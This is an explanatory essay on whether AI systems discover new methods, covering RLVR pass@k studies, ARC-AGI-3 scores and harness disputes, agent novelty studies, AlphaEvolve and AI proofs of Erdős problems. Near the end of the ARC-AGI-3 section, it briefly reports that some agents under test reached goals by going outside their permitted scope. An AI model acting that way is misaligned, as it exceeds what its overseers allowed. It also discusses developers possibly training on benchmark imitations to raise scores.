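Several studies from 2026 suggest that a fall in pass@*k* can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. The researchers attribute this loss to continued training on problems the model already solves often enough. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on it cannot raise pass@256 and may crowd out rarer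 solutions to other problems.

Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. When all the attempts at a problem fail, their method still makes those attempts less likely, which makes other attempts more likely. This avoids the zero signal that Cai and colleagues describe. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems solved. On three larger tests, the change was between zero and 0.4 points.

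Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar trade-off. Training a small model only on hard problems steadily increased its success on problems the base model couldn't solve, but the trained model gradually forgot how to solve easier ones. They think this explains much of the disagreement. Base models already know mathematics well, so they can forget a lot during training, and these losses hide the gains. They have less to forget in unfamiliar domains, which would explain why the earlier ProRL project found improvements from prolonged training there.

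| Study and type of training | Test | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, rarely solved problems | The same | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, all problems | OlympiadBench, 128 attempts | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, hard problems | The same | 68.8% | 69.9% |

Cai and colleagues report larger gains. Their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method shows the model a few worked solutions from a teacher before each round of training, so the new strategies may have come from the teacher.

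Researchers can also interpret the same numbers in opposite ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta tested a model with one billion weights on school mathematics at 13 saved stages of its training. Its success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 attempts. They take the high success rate within 256 attempts as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5%, but other researchers would count the rise to 96.9% as a small gain beyond the base model. The company Cursor did interpret a rise of this kind as wider coverage in its programming model, Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that average performance and the best of several attempts both improved throughout training. This is a company's account of its own product, but it concerns a model built for long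 programming tasks, whereas most of the other studies used small models on mathematics.

### Was the method already there?

Whether a solution was "already in" the base model depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts, but argue that their base models needed only a practical number, such as 128 or 1,024. Limiting attempts to a practical number is sensible for measuring what training adds, but it doesn't separate old methods from new ones.

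Making a rare success common can be part of finding a method, as Move 37 shows. The network that imitated people gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it had about a 63% chance of playing it at least once in 10,000 attempts. The network could therefore already produce the move, but it could not distinguish it from unlikely moves that were not worth playing. Picking it out took search and a trained judgement of positions, and this was much of the discovery. For a language model that already solves a problem one time in three, however, making success more common is mostly practice.

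Pass@*k* also measures only whether answers are right, not how the model reached them. It would rise if a model solved a new problem by using a familiar method with fewer algebra mistakes, but it might not change if the model found a new method for a problem it could already solve. To show that training had produced a new kind of path, researchers would have to compare the solutions themselves, using an agreed standard for what counts as different. They would also need the base model, which companies rarely publish for their most capable systems.

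### Against the four conditions

| Case | Depends on the goal | New in kind | Unfamiliar activity | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | Partly | Arguably | No | No, only Go |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Partly | Yes, compared with their first movements | No | Not shown |
| AdA | Yes | Mostly new combinations | Only in part | No, progress levelled off |
| Language models after reinforcement learning | Yes | Pass@*k* cannot tell | Mostly no | Not shown |

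The entries for dependence on the goal show whether a trained agent acts differently when its goal changes. AdA does, because it receives its goal as part of each task. A trained hide-and-seek agent has no such input. If its makers began to reward hiders for being seen, it would keep building shelters until further training changed its weights, like the agent in the grid that kept heading for a square with no reward.

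The verdicts also depend on whether "the system" means the finished agent or the whole process that trained it. The hide-and-seek agents began by moving at random. Neither the program nor any earlier training had prepared them for the game, and the same process would have produced different behaviour with a different reward. The whole process therefore started with an unfamiliar activity and found ways to use ramps and boxes that were far outside its initial range of behaviour. People built the game world, but nobody wrote those strategies, which took hundreds of millions of games to emerge.

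These cases are good evidence that developers do not have to build a path into a system for the system to use it. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that a system can use only the kinds of path it practised in training, because by the time an agent relies on one of these strategies, it has already practised that strategy in training.

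## Finding the way in an unfamiliar activity after training

To see what a trained system can do without practice, a tester has to give it an activity its training did not cover, keep its weights fixed and offer no instructions. The system then has no practised strategy for the activity to repeat, and the learning procedure cannot find one over millions of attempts, as it did for the hide-and-seek agents. Since the tester does not supply the answer either, the system has to learn within the episode, from what it observes and from what it or its harness records.

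ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to meeting these conditions. It is a set of small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games are meant to be new to a model's developers as well as to the model. Chollet called the ability to handle such tasks developer-aware generalisation.

### Games without instructions

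The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which objects matter or what counts as winning. The models' prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. The games' names are four-character codes, chosen to avoid hints. In s5i5, for example, the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms by clicking on the right cells. A new player has to discover that some cells are controls, what each one does and what to achieve with them.

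The games rely only on very basic knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They don't use letters, numbers, pictures of real objects, or conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Suppose the shortest programs for solving two games have 200 lines each. If someone could write a single program of 200 lines or fewer that solved both, the designers would regard the games as too similar. This test is also useful for judging whether two methods differ in kind, because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes them, although it does depend on how good people are at writing short programs.

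Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps 55 more for its own competition. The private games are harder and use many mechanics that the public ones lack.

The secrecy is a response to what happened with the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, though the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had evidently seen many such puzzles. A company could also make an unfamiliar activity familiar by generating millions of similar puzzles and training on the solutions.

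### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

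The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. An agent that matches the baseline does as well as a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical player.

If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, its score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. An agent that beats the baseline earns a limited bonus, and ARC Prize stops any agent that has taken five times as many actions as the baseline on a level.

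Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the score is

*E* = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + 3 × *S*₃ + 4 × *S*₄ + 5 × *S*₅) / 15

The bonus cannot raise this above the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. Suppose an agent gets through four levels and fails the fifth:

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
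| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

It scored 4.03 out of 15, or about 27%, though it completed most of the game. The overall result is the average across all games.

### From under 1% to 100%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | Standard |
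| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The last four scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. Astra scored close to that with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses the memory features Astra's developer built for the model, so the later models probably had similar help.

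In March, the models made very little progress through the games. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, taking almost four times as many actions as the baseline, would average about 0.5%. Scores improved little that spring. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Astra's score of 62.7% depends on both its progress through the games and the number of actions it used, so it is not the percentage of games solved. An agent could get the same score by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and making no progress in the others.

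In the spring, ARC Prize wrote that machines capable of the highly efficient adaptation that leads to paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". It also argued that AI reasoning depends on how much a model already knows about a domain, while human reasoning does not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, acknowledges that the benchmark's designers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even once it could finish the games. Instead, with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

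Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, far more than the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they tried, before bonuses. The expense affects how practical the method is, but it has no bearing on whether the agent found its own way.

Skill at the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles does not guarantee success in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In late 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.44% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, did almost as well on the puzzles, with 81.7%, but scored only 2.55% on the games. The models may have used different harnesses, but the gap is so large that exploring an unfamiliar game probably requires something that solving puzzles from a few examples does not.

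### What the agent remembers between moves

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and people disagreed about which number to believe.

From one step to the next, the standard harness keeps the notes a model writes in its replies but not its private reasoning. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it also found that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 frames at a time.

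OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available for later moves, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

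According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same approach for every model, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. In September, it tested Astra both ways and decided to publish both kinds of result from then on. In its view, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its own company designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to succeed under the standard harness's conditions.

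| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to keep, so how the adapter handles the conversation may matter more than OpenAI's account suggests. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and others had published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

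ARC Prize has good reasons to prefer the standard harness for comparing models. But to test whether an AI system can find its own path, it makes more sense to count memory as part of the system. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody considered that outside help. Retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI also uses for ordinary work, come with no information about the games. They only preserve what the model has found out for itself.

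Other harnesses do contain part of the path. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme one that let a model write code to search its record of past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and it took the uneven results as evidence that the harnesses contained human strategies that suited some games and not others.

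Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both could be true, because anyone can pay to use the features with OpenAI's models, but a rival cannot use them with its own models. Neither description implies that the adapter included knowledge of how to play.

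### What Astra did

Astra wrote notes to itself in a shorthand it made up as it went along. One entry from the game s5i5, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan to change the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in a set order. Other entries matched each operation to the position of the cell that controls it. In another game, wa30, Astra noted the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west.

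ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. The notes show that Astra had worked out which cells were controls and what they did, and used this to plan several moves ahead. Nobody had given it the rules or the notation. According to ARC Prize, once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

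In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. It made a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze-like game, it began with a program for finding routes. It added a second program for combat with guards and a third that predicted how patrols would move. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results with people's, because the human testers had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad.

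Route-finding programs are decades old and Astra had certainly read about them, so the tools in tu93 are poor evidence of a new kind of method. Like the route planner, Astra applied a general procedure for finding paths. But the planner's makers gave it a map, while Astra had to find out that the game was a maze, which things in it were dangerous and how they moved before it could draw one. Human players also bring general habits, such as trying each key in turn, and we still credit them with working out the game.

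Every solution consists of key presses and clicks, but winning s5i5 relies on quite different rules from winning tu93, and the designers' test with short programs supports treating the two solutions as different in kind. By that standard, Astra found many kinds of path that its makers had not built in, though it is harder to establish whether Astra had rehearsed them.

### Search and practice

An agent can sometimes win these games without understanding them. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a competition with six preview games, three of them hidden from the competitors. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a graph of the game in which each distinct frame was a point and each action was an arrow from one frame to the next. The agent could use the graph to track which actions it had not yet tried from each frame, avoid repeating loops, and keep exploring until it happened to win. It scored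 6.71%. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the frame.

These scores are low, but they are far higher than those of the leading language models on the final games the following March, and neither method involved working out what a game was about. The final version is harder to search. Beyond the tutorial levels, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Searching also uses up actions. A player who has to click two particular cells in the right order, without knowing which, faces nearly 17 million possibilities. Astra used about half as many actions as successful human players, so it cannot have been searching blindly within the games. It could have tried out moves on its own model of the game instead, but it would first have had to get that model right.

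Practice is a more serious alternative. By September, companies had been able to study the public games for six months, and ARC Prize had warned in its paper that a developer could raise its score by training on large numbers of imitations. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot rule this out for Astra, or for the models from Google and Anthropic that caught up within weeks. Such training would not give a model the solutions to the private games, whose mechanics differ from those of the public ones, but it would make working out the rules of a small game on a coloured grid much more familiar. Astra would then be in a similar position to AdA, which had practised discovering hidden rules throughout its training.

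OpenAI offers another example that avoids this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after Sol's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and people have written a great deal about how to play the first one, so the later release date doesn't guarantee that this kind of game was new to Sol.

Even if Astra practised on imitations, the result counts against the strong claim that a trained system can only follow paths it already has, because its developers could not have trained it on the rules of games they had never seen. The result counts less clearly against the weaker claim that a system can find new paths only in the kinds of activity its training covered.

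### When the rules change midway

In ARC-AGI-3, later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. In some other tests, what the person learned earlier stops being correct. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, a person matches cards that differ in colour, shape and number of symbols, and the tester says only "right" or "wrong". After ten right answers in a row, the tester changes the rule without saying so, perhaps from colour to shape. Most healthy adults soon try something else, but many people with damage to the front of the brain keep using the old rule.

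In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called SAIL-ON that applied the same idea to AI. In one version, an agent played a long series of Monopoly games, and the testers changed the game partway through without warning. They measured whether the agent detected the change and how well it played afterwards.

These tests require a system to give up a method as well as find one, and a good memory can make this harder. Suppose an agent sorts cards by whichever rule has succeeded most often, and colour has had 50 more successes than shape when the correct rule changes from colour to shape. Ignoring lucky matches, the agent will need about 50 rounds to switch. An agent that considers only the last five rounds will switch after three, but a few odd results can easily mislead it.

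The harnesses that do well on ARC-AGI-3 could have a similar weakness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where people report their own results on the public games, includes an agent called Retrodict. It must check that a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before making any moves based on that rule. This works very well as long as the rules stay the same. If they changed halfway through, no constant rule would fit the whole record, and the agent would have to consider that its early observations no longer applied. Compaction carries a different risk, because a summary might keep the old rule and drop the observations that supported it.

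If tu93 began to behave differently, Astra's program for comparing predictions with observations would at least detect the change, but we still wouldn't know whether Astra would then revise one rule, start again or decide that its notes were wrong. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A high score is therefore only weak evidence of how an agent would handle such a change.

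### Games that someone designed to be won

ARC Prize does not think Astra's results prove it is an AGI. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof, and it says the games have a narrow format, with closed-ended mechanics and goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

For open-ended adaptivity, the closed format matters more than the label. A designer gave each game a way to win, and at least two people found it within half an hour. The player can therefore assume that a solution exists, that it takes a modest number of key presses and clicks, and that everything needed is on the screen. The guest looking for coffee could not assume any of this. A player of s5i5 also cannot get outside help, as the woman cut off by the flood could by phoning a doctor. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can discover which rules apply, but hardly touches on its ability to find help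 that nobody put there for the purpose.

Whether Astra meets the condition of no fixed limit also remains open. Its success across 55 varied games makes it unlikely that it relied on a short list of tricks, but a score of 100% doesn't show how much further a system could go.

Outside such games, the range of possible paths is wider, and some of them are unwanted. In 2026, some agents under test reached goals by going outside their permitted scope. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* describes this pattern as one of the field's biggest challenges. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where the tester may not know beforehand what a solution would look like or whether one exists.

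## New methods in research and design, or recombinations of old ones

Many problems in research and engineering are unsolved, so a system working on one cannot simply recall the answer, but it may still use an old method. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before gets a new answer by a procedure they learned at school.

Researchers have begun to examine AI systems' methods as well as their results. Several studies from 2026 found mostly rearrangements of human ideas. In the same year, AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

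### Taking methods apart

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying bird species in photographs, detecting emotions in text and forecasting the weather. Each agent attempted each task with and without a prepared set of research papers, which made 72 combinations. In each, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions.

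To judge novelty, the researchers collected 327 human entries for these tasks and broke the methods down into modules, each with a list of the options people had chosen. Language models drafted the lists and human experts corrected them. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ, and an agent's method gets its distance from the nearest human one. Suppose bird recognition has four modules:

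| Module | Human method 1 | Human method 2 | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Type A | Type B | Type A |
| Training pictures | Whole birds | Heads only | Heads only |
| Measure of error | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Final answer | From one network | From one network | Average of five networks |

The agent's method differs from each human method in two modules, so its distance is 2. But the method may contain nothing new if people have already averaged networks in some other method for the same task.

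The agents' methods had a distance of 0 in 45.3% of cases and a distance of 1 in another 28.4%. Only 3.2% did not fit the modules at all, and none of these ranked in the top quarter for its task. The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations, eight of them on the emotion task. In all ten, the best method combined the predictions of several models, which is a very old technique.

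Yang and colleagues emphasise that 96.8% of the methods fell within spaces derived from human designs. This is weaker evidence against novelty than it sounds, because when an agent did something new within an existing module, they added it to the list of options and still counted the method as inside the space. Even an entirely new way of training a network would have counted as inside, because it is a way of training. A more informative figure is that people had already made 95.3% of the individual choices in those methods.

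The software around the model also made a large difference to how closely its methods resembled human ones. The agent MLEvolve used GPT-5.5, as Codex did, but only 16.4% of its methods were within one module of a human method. For every other agent, the figure was at least 68%. MLEvolve also had the worst results overall, so moving away from human designs did not help in this experiment.

### One new design in 72

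In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to design parts of computers. The researchers checked the novelty of 72 designs from six coding tasks, each with three levels of help. They counted a design as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known techniques and tune their settings, and one design qualified.

GPT-5.5's rule managed a cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it may soon need. When the cache is full, the standard rule discards whatever has gone unused for longest. GPT-5.5's rule scrambled several memory addresses together into a number and used that to choose what to discard, which is close to choosing at random. It was also more likely to discard data stored near the incoming data, and it protected half of each section that it had marked as busy. It performed 0.91 times as well as the standard rule.

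GPT-5.5 produced this design in the setting with the least help, where it could not run a simulation before submitting and so could not find out that the idea was bad. The agents were also poor at predicting how their designs would perform, with a median error between 81% and 99%. A designer who can neither test an idea nor predict its effects has good reason to stay with standard techniques. But none of the 48 designs that the agents submitted with access to a simulator or its code counted as novel.

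This is weak evidence for a general conclusion, because each agent tried each task only once per setting, and the judge of novelty was Gemma 4 31B, itself one of the four competitors. The standard for novelty is also strict. The tournament predictor, a well-known design for predicting which way a program will branch, might have failed it when it was new, because it consists of two simpler predictors and a part that chooses between them.

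### More novel than the medal winners

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, compared AI solutions to ten Kaggle competitions with the solutions people had published, between 877 and 3,747 for each competition. Software found the human solutions most similar to each AI solution, and GPT-5 then rated how far the AI solution differed from them, on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated medal-winning human solutions in the same way:

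| Source of the solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Bronze medallists | 0.293 |
| Silver medallists | 0.524 |
| Gold medallists | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B, with two different harnesses | 0.800 and 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 1.423 |
| AI solutions written for a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions scored nearly twice as high for novelty as the gold medallists', but only 17 of its 80 runs (21.25%) did well enough for a medal. A competent solution to the wrong problem (last row) has the highest novelty score in the table, so a high score may reflect either an original idea or one that doesn't suit the task.

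In one run, GPT-5 had to recognise diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. It began with a conventional approach and reached the maximum novelty score with its fourth solution. It then kept refining this new approach while its accuracy stayed the same for six solutions in a row. This was typical. Bhushan and colleagues looked at 92 solutions that were very novel but scored badly, and in 87% of cases the agent went on refining the same idea.

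The results may be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that agents stay close to human methods, though the two seem to conflict. An average of 1.4 on a scale that goes up to 4 is still fairly close. The agents may mostly rearrange familiar parts, while medal winners stay even closer to what others have done. These medallists had good reason to, because they submitted their solutions after the competition had ended, when they could study what had worked for everyone else.

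The ratings also warrant some caution. Bhushan and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with people's on 300 solutions and found a correlation of 0.73, but they tested only judgements of whether a solution differed from the agent's own earlier attempts, not whether it differed from all earlier human work.

### Breeding pictures without a goal

Competitions reward people for copying what works, but Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, gave its users no target. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each point's colour from its position. A user picked a favourite, the software produced altered copies of it, and the user picked again. Anyone could continue from a picture someone else had published. One picture of a car descended from pictures of a face, an eye and a frog.

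Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and put vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, in the place of people. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, and in each session the model chose from 15 pictures at a time over 20 rounds. The researchers measured how well the resulting collection depicted 1,824 kinds of object, and how widely the pictures varied in appearance and in what their captions described. Higher numbers are better:

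| Who chose the pictures | Objects depicted | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The single model's pictures were more recognisable than those from random choice, but hardly more varied. It often published dozens of slight variations on one shape, such as a fox or a fishbone. It also took smaller steps. Its own car, for example, descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

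Random choices in a quarter of the rounds increased the variety but made the pictures less sharp. A model that could see only the current pictures published many duplicates. A little memory helped, but when the model could see ten earlier steps, it filled its collections with pictures of nearly identical soda cans.

Assigning the model 1,000 different personalities made its pictures almost as varied as people's, and slightly more varied on one measure. One personality was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay". However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in collections with many personalities were noisy patterns that the researchers could not interpret, which may have distorted the caption-based measure.

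People's pictures look better than the AI's in the samples, and Earle and colleagues agree. But Picbreeder's human users were many people with different tastes, while the AI users were copies of one model. The experiment doesn't show that any one person would have produced such a varied collection, so some of the gap may come from comparing a crowd with an individual.

### AlphaEvolve

In 2025, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that combines a language model with an evolutionary search. It works like this:

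1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores it.
5. It stores promising programs, keeps some variety among them, and returns to step 2.

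AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications for two four-by-four grids. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four grid can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller grids, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for grids of complex numbers.

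The system found the 48-step procedure by starting from a fairly standard program for finding such procedures and repeatedly changing it, rather than by writing out the steps directly. The procedure was new, and mathematicians had not found it in 56 years. But the discovery was exploratory in Boden's terms, because people had long known exactly what form such a procedure must take and how to check one.

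AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Each problem had to be one for which someone could write a scoring program.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Most mathematical questions require a proof, which is harder to score than a list of 48 steps. By 2026, companies were announcing AI proofs of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats four complaints about these announcements that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a lecture that year: companies announce successes but not failures, they often do not disclose the cost, mathematicians may have guided the model, and part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

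Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Bloom is a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of the problems Paul Erdős posed. They fixed the list of problems in advance so that they could measure a success rate. Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and interesting, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance.

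Five models took the test. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the two kinds of result apart, and a later page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), adds solutions from elsewhere:

| | Fixed-budget test | All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | Solved by anyone by 29 October 2026 |
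|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 | 17 of 68 |
| Conditions | One attempt each, up to $300 | Repeated attempts, larger budgets | Any |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 | Unknown |

Including failed attempts, Epoch spent more than $44,000 for each problem solved, although the successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Astra's successes were not all luck, since it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. All 172 of Epoch's attempts at the unsolved problems failed.

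These scores may understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before translating it into Lean.

Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs in October 2026. Some came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check, and TNW reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without them. Epoch had listed the solutions to its own problems by the end of the month, but those are only a small part of the release. The rest need separate checking, which takes experts a long time when the proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose.

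A correct proof may use only old ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Bloom thinks that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". He makes an exception for three famous problems that had been the subject of many papers, including the unit distance problem.

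### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved his conjecture about the answer.

Erdős's own method used a square grid. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, a point in the middle of the grid has four others at distance 1. That makes about two pairs for every point, since each pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts points that were 5 apart at distance 1, so a point in the middle now has twelve others at that distance. Four lie five steps along a row or column, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about six pairs for every point.

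Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more ways. With these distances, the number of pairs per point grows without limit, but eventually more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*, even *n* to the power 0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow as fast as a fixed power. To disprove this, the model had to show that some arrangements do so for some positive power, however small.

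According to Quanta Magazine, the model's proof drew on a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. The proof is 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, largely because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had translated into Lean.

So the model connected existing theory with a problem that experts had worked on for almost 80 years without making that connection succeed. The method was new in kind compared with what people had tried on this problem, but within mathematics as a whole it was a new combination of existing tools. Bloom calls the solutions to the three famous problems "a watershed moment", and Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being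 done".

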